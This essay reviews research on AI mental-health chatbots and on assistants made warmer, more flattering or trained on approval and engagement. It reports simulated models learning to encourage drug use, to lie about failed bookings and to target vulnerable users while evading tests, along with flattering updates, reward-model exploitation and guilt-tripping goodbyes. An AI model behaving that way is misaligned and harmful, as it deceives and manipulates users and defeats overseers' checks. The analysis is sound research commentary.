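In a Swedish trial described in Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), participants followed the same internet CBT program for social anxiety and got feedback from either an AI or a human therapist. They expected more from the human, but social anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. AI feedback may be nearly as good as human feedback, or most of the improvement may have come from the program that both groups followed.

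Chatbots have a clearer advantage in keeping people engaged. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a company's blog post, describes a trial of 540 people in which a generative CBT app got 2.4 times as much engagement as a digital workbook. But more engagement doesn't guarantee better mood, and simply offering a chatbot may not help. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

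### Adapting to the person

None of these trials measured how much tailoring a conversation to the person adds to its effect. Researchers could test this by giving all participants equally long and fluent conversations, but letting the chatbot use personal history and current mood for only half the participants. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

Older chatbots, which followed scripts, allow an indirect comparison. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot tested a scripted one, Woebot, on college students. Two weeks of use reduced depression by about 0.44 SD compared with reading information. That matches the effect of ChatMind and ChatGPT, which generated new replies each time. The trials had different users and controls, so they can't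 show whether generated replies work better than scripted ones, and *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found few studies that compared the two types directly.

Anxiety fell more among people who used the personalised features of the generative CBT app. But they chose to use those features, and people who put more effort into a program may improve more anyway.

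In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomised 45 students to a chatbot trained in dialectical behaviour therapy skills, a general chatbot or a static web page. Students using the specialised chatbot began to use more positive language, and their shift was 0.99 standard deviations greater than that of students using the general one. That is a large difference, but as with the word counts in Facebook's experiment, the students' language may have changed without any change in how they felt.

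Cachia and colleagues tested whether Flourish worked better for some students than others. No demographic characteristic or measure of initial mental health remained a significant moderator after correction for multiple tests. If everyone benefits equally, selecting who receives a program does not increase its benefit. But with about 350 people at the end, the trial could reliably detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample only if it was roughly half an SD or larger. An average effect of 0.33 SD could still reflect an effect of 0.55 in one half and 0.11 in the other.

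The moderators were also fixed traits, so the result provides no evidence about whether choosing the right moment helps. Every Flourish user got the personalised version. If Sunnie successfully adapted to each student, that could itself have made the benefits similar across students.

The chatbots may not have adapted very well. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research in which chatbots showed a lot of empathy but were inconsistent at fitting CBT techniques to the individual. Flourish ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and newer models are far better than both. These might adapt more skilfully, but the trials so far can't show how much that would help.

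### Why Therabot's effect was larger

Therabot's users were initially more depressed than StayWell's, at about 15.5 points compared with 11, so they had more room to improve. Flourish's students were not selected for symptoms, which may be why their depression didn't change. But initial severity can't fully explain the different results, because StayWell's participants were also moderately depressed on average and its adaptive program had an effect of only about 0.1.

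The intervention was probably stronger too, because six hours of CBT-based conversation gives someone far more time to work through a problem than two months of one-line tips. Flourish users spent only 5 to 20 minutes a week on the app, or at most two hours over the whole trial. But the trials didn't randomise the amount of use, so they can't show that the extra hours caused the larger effect.

The comparison with a waiting list probably accounts for some of the rest. StayWell's random texts also provided daily attention but worked no better than its mood question, so attention alone may do little. But a conversation with an AI therapist could raise much higher hopes than a text about gratitude, and Therabot's trial cannot separate the effect of those hopes from the effect of the therapy.

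A supervised chatbot can therefore probably help depressed adults more than a typical text program, by between the pooled 0.21 and Therabot's 0.6. The trials provide no evidence that this extra benefit comes from the chatbot adapting to each person.

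## Chatbots made warmer or more personal

People often take their troubles to a general assistant such as ChatGPT instead of a therapy app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants. Several trials have given such an assistant a voice, a warmer manner or a memory and measured how its users felt. Warmth made people like the assistant more and want to use it more, but barely changed their mental health over four weeks.

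### Time spent with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal prompts, such as what they were most grateful for, impersonal prompts, or any topic.

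The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small effects. People who used either voice ended up about 0.05 SD less lonely than people who typed, and those who used the expressive voice were 0.15 SD less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people about 0.04 SD lonelier than open-ended ones, but also slightly reduced dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

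Those figures are adjusted for how long each person chatted, which undermines the randomisation because the assigned condition affected chatting time. Typists averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Matching people on chatting time therefore compares unusually keen typists with ordinary voice users. In their October 2025 revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. By a rough calculation, the trial could reliably have detected a difference in loneliness of about 0.1 standard deviations between text and voice.

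Heavier users did fare worse on all four outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had, but nobody assigned them to chat more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier.

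*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger French experiment that did randomise use. The researchers asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The treated group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that people enjoyed the conversations.

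This is the best evidence that regular personal conversations with an AI can do harm on average. The harm may be slight, though, because a trial that large can reliably detect an effect as small as 0.05 SD. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and thinking about personal matters every day might lower mood even without a chatbot. A control group that kept a diary would help separate those explanations.

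Smaller studies had such controls but found no harm. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new students spent two weeks either texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those texting a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. However, Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students' negative mood fell right after they used the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

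Long-term evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people who are already unhappy may seek out AI companions.

### How a steering vector works

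To test the effect of warmth itself, Kirk and colleagues precisely controlled a chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. They varied the chatbot's "relationship-seeking", which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in a continuing relationship.

1. Language models wrote thousands of test conversations, each with two possible replies. One reply sought a relationship and the other kept its distance.
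2. The researchers took an existing model, Llama-3.1-70B, and chose one of its intermediate layers. At each layer, the model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations.
3. They trained a vector, v, to make the warm reply more likely and the cold reply less likely when software added it to the activations. Subtracting it had to do the reverse.
4. During a conversation, software added the vector at a chosen strength, λ:

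new activations = original activations + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. Positive values make it warmer and negative values make it colder.

Training scores a candidate vector by how much it changes the probability, P, of each reply:

score = log(P of warm reply with v / P without v) − log(P of cold reply with v / P without v)

Suppose adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one. The score is then log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4. An algorithm adjusts the numbers in v to raise the scores across all the examples and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

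Kirk and colleagues steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be warm, because users can override a chatbot's instructions. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 percent. Any effect of the warmer chatbot could therefore come partly from flattery.

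### More warmth, up to a point

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

People liked the chatbot most at λ = 0.5 and less at λ = 1. Attachment to the chatbot and interest in having an AI companion in the future also peaked at λ = 0.5. The researchers scored 100 models and put the typical assistant released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, which is closer to 0.5 than to the coldest versions in the trial.

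The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People had grown tired of the warm chatbots and used to the cold ones. A company that used ratings of first conversations to decide how warm to make a chatbot would overestimate how much people would enjoy that warmth a month later.

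The curve describes an average, and each person kept one setting all month. Some people might prefer λ = 1 and others λ = −0.5. A closed loop could search for each person's preferred setting, but we can't tell from the trial how much that would add.

### Attachment and mental health

The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). Kirk and colleagues reported the last two rows in SDs. The other rows were converted to SDs by assuming that ratings from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25 points.

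| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points | Approximate effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | 0.30 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | 0.01 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | 0.41 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | 0.24 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | 0.23 |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 | 0.10 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | – | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
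| Social health after four weeks | – | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and contact with other people. The intervals in brackets are narrow enough to rule out a benefit or harm from warmth as large as the 0.15 for adaptive apps. The brief lift in mood also shrank over the month.

These results compare two chatbots, so they don't show how either affects people compared with no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues tried to estimate this using a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. People who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health (by 0.09 SD) than people who had one session, while those who discussed emotional topics were no better off. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and the interval reported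 for politics, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on 0.09, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.

The topic of conversation had a slightly clearer effect on mental health than the chatbot's warmth. In the randomised month-long trial, emotional conversations left people with 0.06 SD worse emotional health than political ones (interval 0.01 to 0.11), although they relied on the AI more. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found a similar short-term pattern among 2,302 British adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Right afterwards, people who had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships scored 0.09 lower on a combined wellbeing measure than people who had chatted about hobbies. The difference was gone two to three weeks later.

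If personal conversations are slightly worse for mood than other kinds, the French result may be due more to what people talked about than to talking with an AI. People also discuss painful subjects in therapy, but a therapist or a program like Therabot is then meant to help them change something.

### Flattery with the same tone

Kirk and colleagues' vector raised warmth and flattery together. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery more directly. Three versions of GPT-4o had the same instructions on tone and style, but one affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal decisions with one of these chatbots or were given no chatbot. The prompts concerned questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship,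 where agreement could do the most damage.

People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after conversations. Compared with users of the neutral version, they also moved 0.19 SD closer to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. But their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of people with the other two chatbots.

Users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seems less satisfying when an AI provides understanding so easily. That is plausible, but the comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The researchers had also planned this measure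 as exploratory, and the effect needs replication.

### Memory and personal details

Three trials gave general assistants personal information about only some of their users to test whether tailoring the conversation to the person helped.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, half the participants used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by three points, but had no detectable effect on how engaging people found it or on their emotional or social health. Each half had about 1,000 people, so a benefit much larger than 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely.

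In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. The chatbot used either a memory of previous days, a profile based on a long questionnaire, or no stored personal information. People grew closer to the chatbot at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory increased average closeness by about 0.01 between-person standard deviations and the profile by 0.04, each with a margin of error of about 0.15.

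After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were also less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, so those instructions are a better explanation than the memory.

Luettgau and colleagues report the only clear gain. When GPT-4o had people's questionnaire answers and details of their problems, 77.7 percent of people later said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not. Their wellbeing two to three weeks later was also 0.05 higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08). Both groups discussed the same kinds of problem with the same model, so these gains came from the targeting. But the personalised advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies (difference 0, margin 0.06).

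All three trials used fairly crude personalisation. It relied on a few weeks of summaries or one questionnaire, which is very little compared with years of messages, calendar entries and health data. The chatbots also did not test which replies improved a particular person's mood and then use more of them.

### Wanting an assistant and benefiting from it

Changing a chatbot's manner affected how much people wanted it more than it affected their wellbeing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth raised sadness at parting and interest in future AI companionship by about a quarter of a standard deviation each, but did not measurably improve emotional health. Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people briefly try all three of their chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely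 than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Part of this gap comes from what the questions measure. A chatbot can easily change how people answer questions about it, while depression also depends on work, health and other people. It would be fairer to compare how much people want the chatbot with an equally direct benefit. Helpfulness is the nearest such measure in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and warmth didn't raise that either.

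Kirk and colleagues go further, arguing that wanting grew over the month while liking declined, as in addiction. The evidence for this is weaker. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose mostly in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people may have been reacting to that instead. They also felt less understood over the month.

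They also classified 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their wanting rose. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more would fall into this group. But the classification uses only the direction of each change, however small. If the final week raised nearly everyone's sadness, the warm chatbot would produce more "dependent" users simply because its novelty wore off.

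Participants' behaviour provides some evidence of attachment. At the end of the trial, they could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent said goodbye. The published odds ratio implies that about 28 percent did so after a single session. Again, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one session or a month. Within the month-long trial, the average goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots, though it was highest for moderately warm ones.

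The trials also set how often people were supposed to chat, so they provide little evidence about whether attachment leads to heavier use. Fang and colleagues, however, set only a minimum, and people spent 11 percent longer each day with the expressive voice than with the neutral one.

The models in most of these trials, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, are much weaker than the assistants people use in December 2026. A newer assistant might give advice that solves a problem, which could improve wellbeing where these models did not. It might also be better at making people feel understood, the outcome that warmth changed most.

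## Assistants trained on approval or engagement

The researchers in the warmth and flattery trials chose how their chatbots behaved. A company can instead let training shape the behaviour by adjusting the model to increase a reward. The reward can include approval, such as a thumbs-up, or engagement, such as another message. The company releases a model, records how people respond, and trains the next version on those responses before releasing it. This is also a closed loop, but each cycle takes weeks and involves millions of people at once. Such training has repeatedly raised engagement, but the companies that published the results did not report its effect on users' mood.

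### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to thousands of users, all played by other language models.
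2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. Training makes the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model begins the next round.

Within a few rounds, the model was behaving badly in all four kinds of conversation tested. Users tempted by drugs gave better ratings to encouragement, so the model learned to encourage drug use. It learned to tell people their booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. It also endorsed extreme political views and left out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful.

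Williams and colleagues designed these users to like such replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does show that a model will learn to exploit a weakness in training if one exists. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by giving the weakness to only 2 percent of users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

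To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80 percent of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10 percent approve of encouragement, while among the vulnerable 2 percent of users, 20 percent approve of honest advice and 90 percent approve of encouragement.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

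This can happen without anyone targeting vulnerable people. The third policy earns the most approval, and a company that looked only at the average would see a gain of 1.4 percentage points and no sign of a problem.

The method also avoids StayWell's shortage of data about each person. A model trained on all users' ratings can learn how a type of user responds and apply that to a new user from the first message, as long as the conversation contains some clue to that user's type.

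The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the model that targeted 2 percent of users, because it behaved normally with everyone else.

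No real person took part in the study, so nobody's mood changed. The training also rewarded approval within one or two replies. When Williams and colleagues tried to reward it over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not get noticeably more harmful. The study is therefore evidence about what approval training can produce, but it provides little evidence about a program that plans a user's mood over months.

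*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings from real users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with the potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their judgement, got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply to the same message. But a company that trained on those ratings without correcting for the difference could be rewarding conversations that risk disempowering users.

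### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people far more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

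OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

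Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

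By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for flattery and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

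The episode is good evidence that changing the rewards can alter how an assistant treats hundreds of millions of people within days. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that separates their effects. Nor has it published any measurement of users' mood during those days. The company noticed quickly because the flattery was obvious to many people. A model that flattered only one user in fifty, as in the simulation, could have stayed in use much longer.

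### Rewarding engagement

Two companies have published experiments in which they trained chatbots for engagement and tested them on real users. The older experiment comes from Chai, an app for talking to AI characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to predict how a user would respond to a reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies, usually four, and the software sent the one predicted to get the best response.

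They tried three predictions on separate groups of new users and compared each group with users whose chatbot did no such selection.

| What the small model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first version made conversations much longer, but the second brought more people back a month later. The choice of reward therefore determines which kind of engagement a company gets. Rewarding approval, measured by star ratings, did less to lengthen conversations. Choosing the replies most likely to earn four stars, the maximum, lengthened conversations by only about 1 percent, perhaps because 84 percent of ratings were four stars and so carried little information. Choosing the replies most likely to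 earn at least three stars lengthened them by about 10 percent.

The 30 percent rise is on a different scale from the effects on mood in earlier sections, and Irvine and colleagues report only the relative change. If 10 percent of users would normally return on day 30, the best version would have raised that to 13 percent. Assuming that people's inclination to return follows a bell curve, this is an effect of about 0.16 SD, almost the same as the 0.15 for adaptive apps.

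Meta has since used a similar approach on a larger scale to train the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of this model. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Predictions of whether a user would keep talking or give a thumbs-up helped select further training examples.

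The company ran a week-long test of each of the eight versions it released to the public, comparing it with the model it would replace. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them. The second figure covers only people who used the characters at all that week, so it could rise partly because casual users left. A week is also too short to tell whether gains last. In the warmth trial, people found warm chatbots more engaging, but that advantage shrank by more than half over a month.

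The scoring model rated the failed version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high rate, yet use among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the scoring model, so the replies earned high scores without being more engaging. They now treat a rate above 65 percent as a warning. A program trained on *predicted* mood would presumably have the same problem, and past some point it would keep raising the prediction but stop improving the mood itself, or start damaging it.

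### Emotional appeals at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o chat briefly with characters on six apps, 200 times on each, and then send a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the characters' answers used emotional pressure, such as asking why the user was leaving so soon or implying that the character would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. On the sixth, the student wellbeing app Flourish, no answers used emotional pressure.

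The audit doesn't show what caused the behaviour. Training for engagement could produce it, but so could a company's instructions, or a model imitating clingy characters from fiction. On several of these apps, users write the characters themselves.

An experiment then tested whether such answers work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

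| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | – |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 1.02 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 0.52 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 0.60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 0.44 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.38 |

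An effect of 1.02 is larger than almost any in the mood trials, but it amounts to 82 seconds. It looks so large because most people who got a polite farewell left immediately, which leaves little variation to divide the difference by. The effect was also measured in the minutes right after the message.

Curiosity explained the extra time people stayed after the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative answers, because people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not seem to be why they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. This is fairly direct evidence that a chatbot can increase engagement while annoying its users, though nobody checked whether the annoyance lasted.

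Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Rewarding a model for getting one more message might therefore train it to cling when users say goodbye, a habit that might disappear if the company instead rewarded it for bringing people back after a month.

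### Flattery and judgement

Training on approval could also change what people believe about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39 percent of the time. The models did so about 87 percent of the time, if the reported "48 percent more" means percentage points, as it appears to. They also sided with the writer in 51 percent of Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

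In the paper's most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After one conversation, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot disapproved. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends, and 0.61 points more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. These effects are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published intervals.

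Those are large effects for one conversation, but they concern the specific belief it was about. They also come from comparing two extremes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from people doubting themselves after an AI disapproved of them. Nobody judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some of the people who lost interest in apologising may have done nothing wrong.

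A later experiment suggests that the measured effect of flattery depends heavily on what it is compared with. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose three-week trial found no effect of flattery on emotional wellbeing, also compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a single-conversation study of 1,099 people. Flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The questions differed from Cheng and colleagues', so the results don't contradict each other, but flattery alone may harm judgement less than the earlier figures imply.

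In another of their experiments, with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). If people acted on that feeling, flattery could reduce the support they get from others without lowering their mood at the time.

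### Counting distressed users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

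| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. As with stress detectors, false alarms can make up much of the count. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 700 people per million, or 0.07 percent, and about 300 of them would be false alarms. It would also miss anyone who was ill but didn't mention it.

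Even perfect counts would not show how ChatGPT affected these people. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common before chatbots, so any service with 800 million users will have many who experience them. People may also turn to ChatGPT because they are in crisis. To find out whether ChatGPT makes things worse, we would need to know how the same people would have fared without it or with a different version.

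For the same reason, the counts can't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it had raised the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.14 to 0.15 percent, an increase of 80,000 people a week, the published figure would still be 0.15 percent. The same would be true if it had lowered the share to 0.15 percent from a higher level.

OpenAI also estimated that, after an update to GPT-5, 65 to 80 percent fewer replies in such conversations fell short of its standards in everyday use. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The company did not report whether users felt better afterwards.

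The lawsuits against Character.AI raise the same question about cause in individual cases. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families have sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A lawsuit may bring out evidence about what happened to one person, but neither the claims nor the bankruptcy measures how much the chatbots affected users.

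### Lost time or harm to a few

One interpretation is that training for engagement mainly increases the time people spend with chatbots. Companies have repeatedly raised use, while warmer and more flattering chatbots left average emotional health unchanged after three or four weeks. If someone talks to a chatbot for half an hour a day and a new version increases that by 19 percent, they spend about six more minutes a day, or 35 hours a year. Whether that is a loss depends on what they would have done instead. The extra use could still affect mood if it replaced dinners with friends, as the large French experiment suggests.

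Engagement may not be inherently easier to change than mood, because the Chai result is no larger than the pooled effect of adaptive apps when both are expressed in standard deviations. But companies have far more data on engagement. They can measure it after every reply, test a change on 10,000 people and build the next version on the result. Mood would probably be easier to change too if a company measured it that often and trained its assistant to affect it.

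The other interpretation is that average mood is the wrong measure because the harm falls on a few people. The simulated model gave good advice to 98 percent of users, so a trial of 2,000 such users would include only about 40 whom it harmed. Real trials may include even fewer if people in a severe crisis are less likely to sign up for a month of questionnaires. However, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected the judgement of many kinds of people, with little sign that it worked only on a susceptible minority. Nobody seems to have shown that a commercial assistant has learned to single out vulnerable users.

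For the average user, the trials support the first interpretation, at least over a few weeks. They can't rule out the second, but a large company could test it. OpenAI already tries new models on randomly chosen users and has software that detects signs of suicidal planning. It could train one model with thumbs ratings and one without, give each to 1 percent of its users, and compare how often the software detects those signs. With 8 million people and about 12,000 expected cases in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 4 percent. It would also have to ask some users how they were doing, because a warmer model might lead more people to confide suicidal thoughts they already had.

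## How large a closed loop's effect can be

No trial has yet combined a good sensor, a strong action and a program that learns about one person for months. The table lists the main cases. Effect sizes are in SDs, and a positive figure for symptoms or sleep means improvement.

| Case | Sensor | Action | Reward or rule | Control | Effect size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive apps, pooled | Mostly self-report | Exercises by phone | Mostly fixed rules | Various | 0.15, all outcomes | 1 week to 6 months |
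| Medical interns | Mood ratings | Phone messages | None (random) | Weeks without messages | −0.02, mood | 26 weeks |
| StayWell | Daily mood rating | Text tips | Mood rating | Random tips | 0.13, depression | 60 days |
| DIAMANTE | Phone step count | Walking texts | Steps | Random texts | 0.24, steps | 24 weeks |
| NightWare | Heart rate, movement | Vibration | Personal threshold | Sham watch | 0.30, sleep quality | 30 days |
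| UCSF implant | Brain activity | Electrical pulses | Fixed threshold | None | One patient, score fell 58% | 12 days |
| Hostile posts on X | None | Adding or demoting posts | Fixed rule | Unchanged feed | About 0.2, anger | 7 days |
| Five new feed rankings | None | Changing the feed | Fixed rules | Ordinary feeds | 0.00, wellbeing | 6 months |
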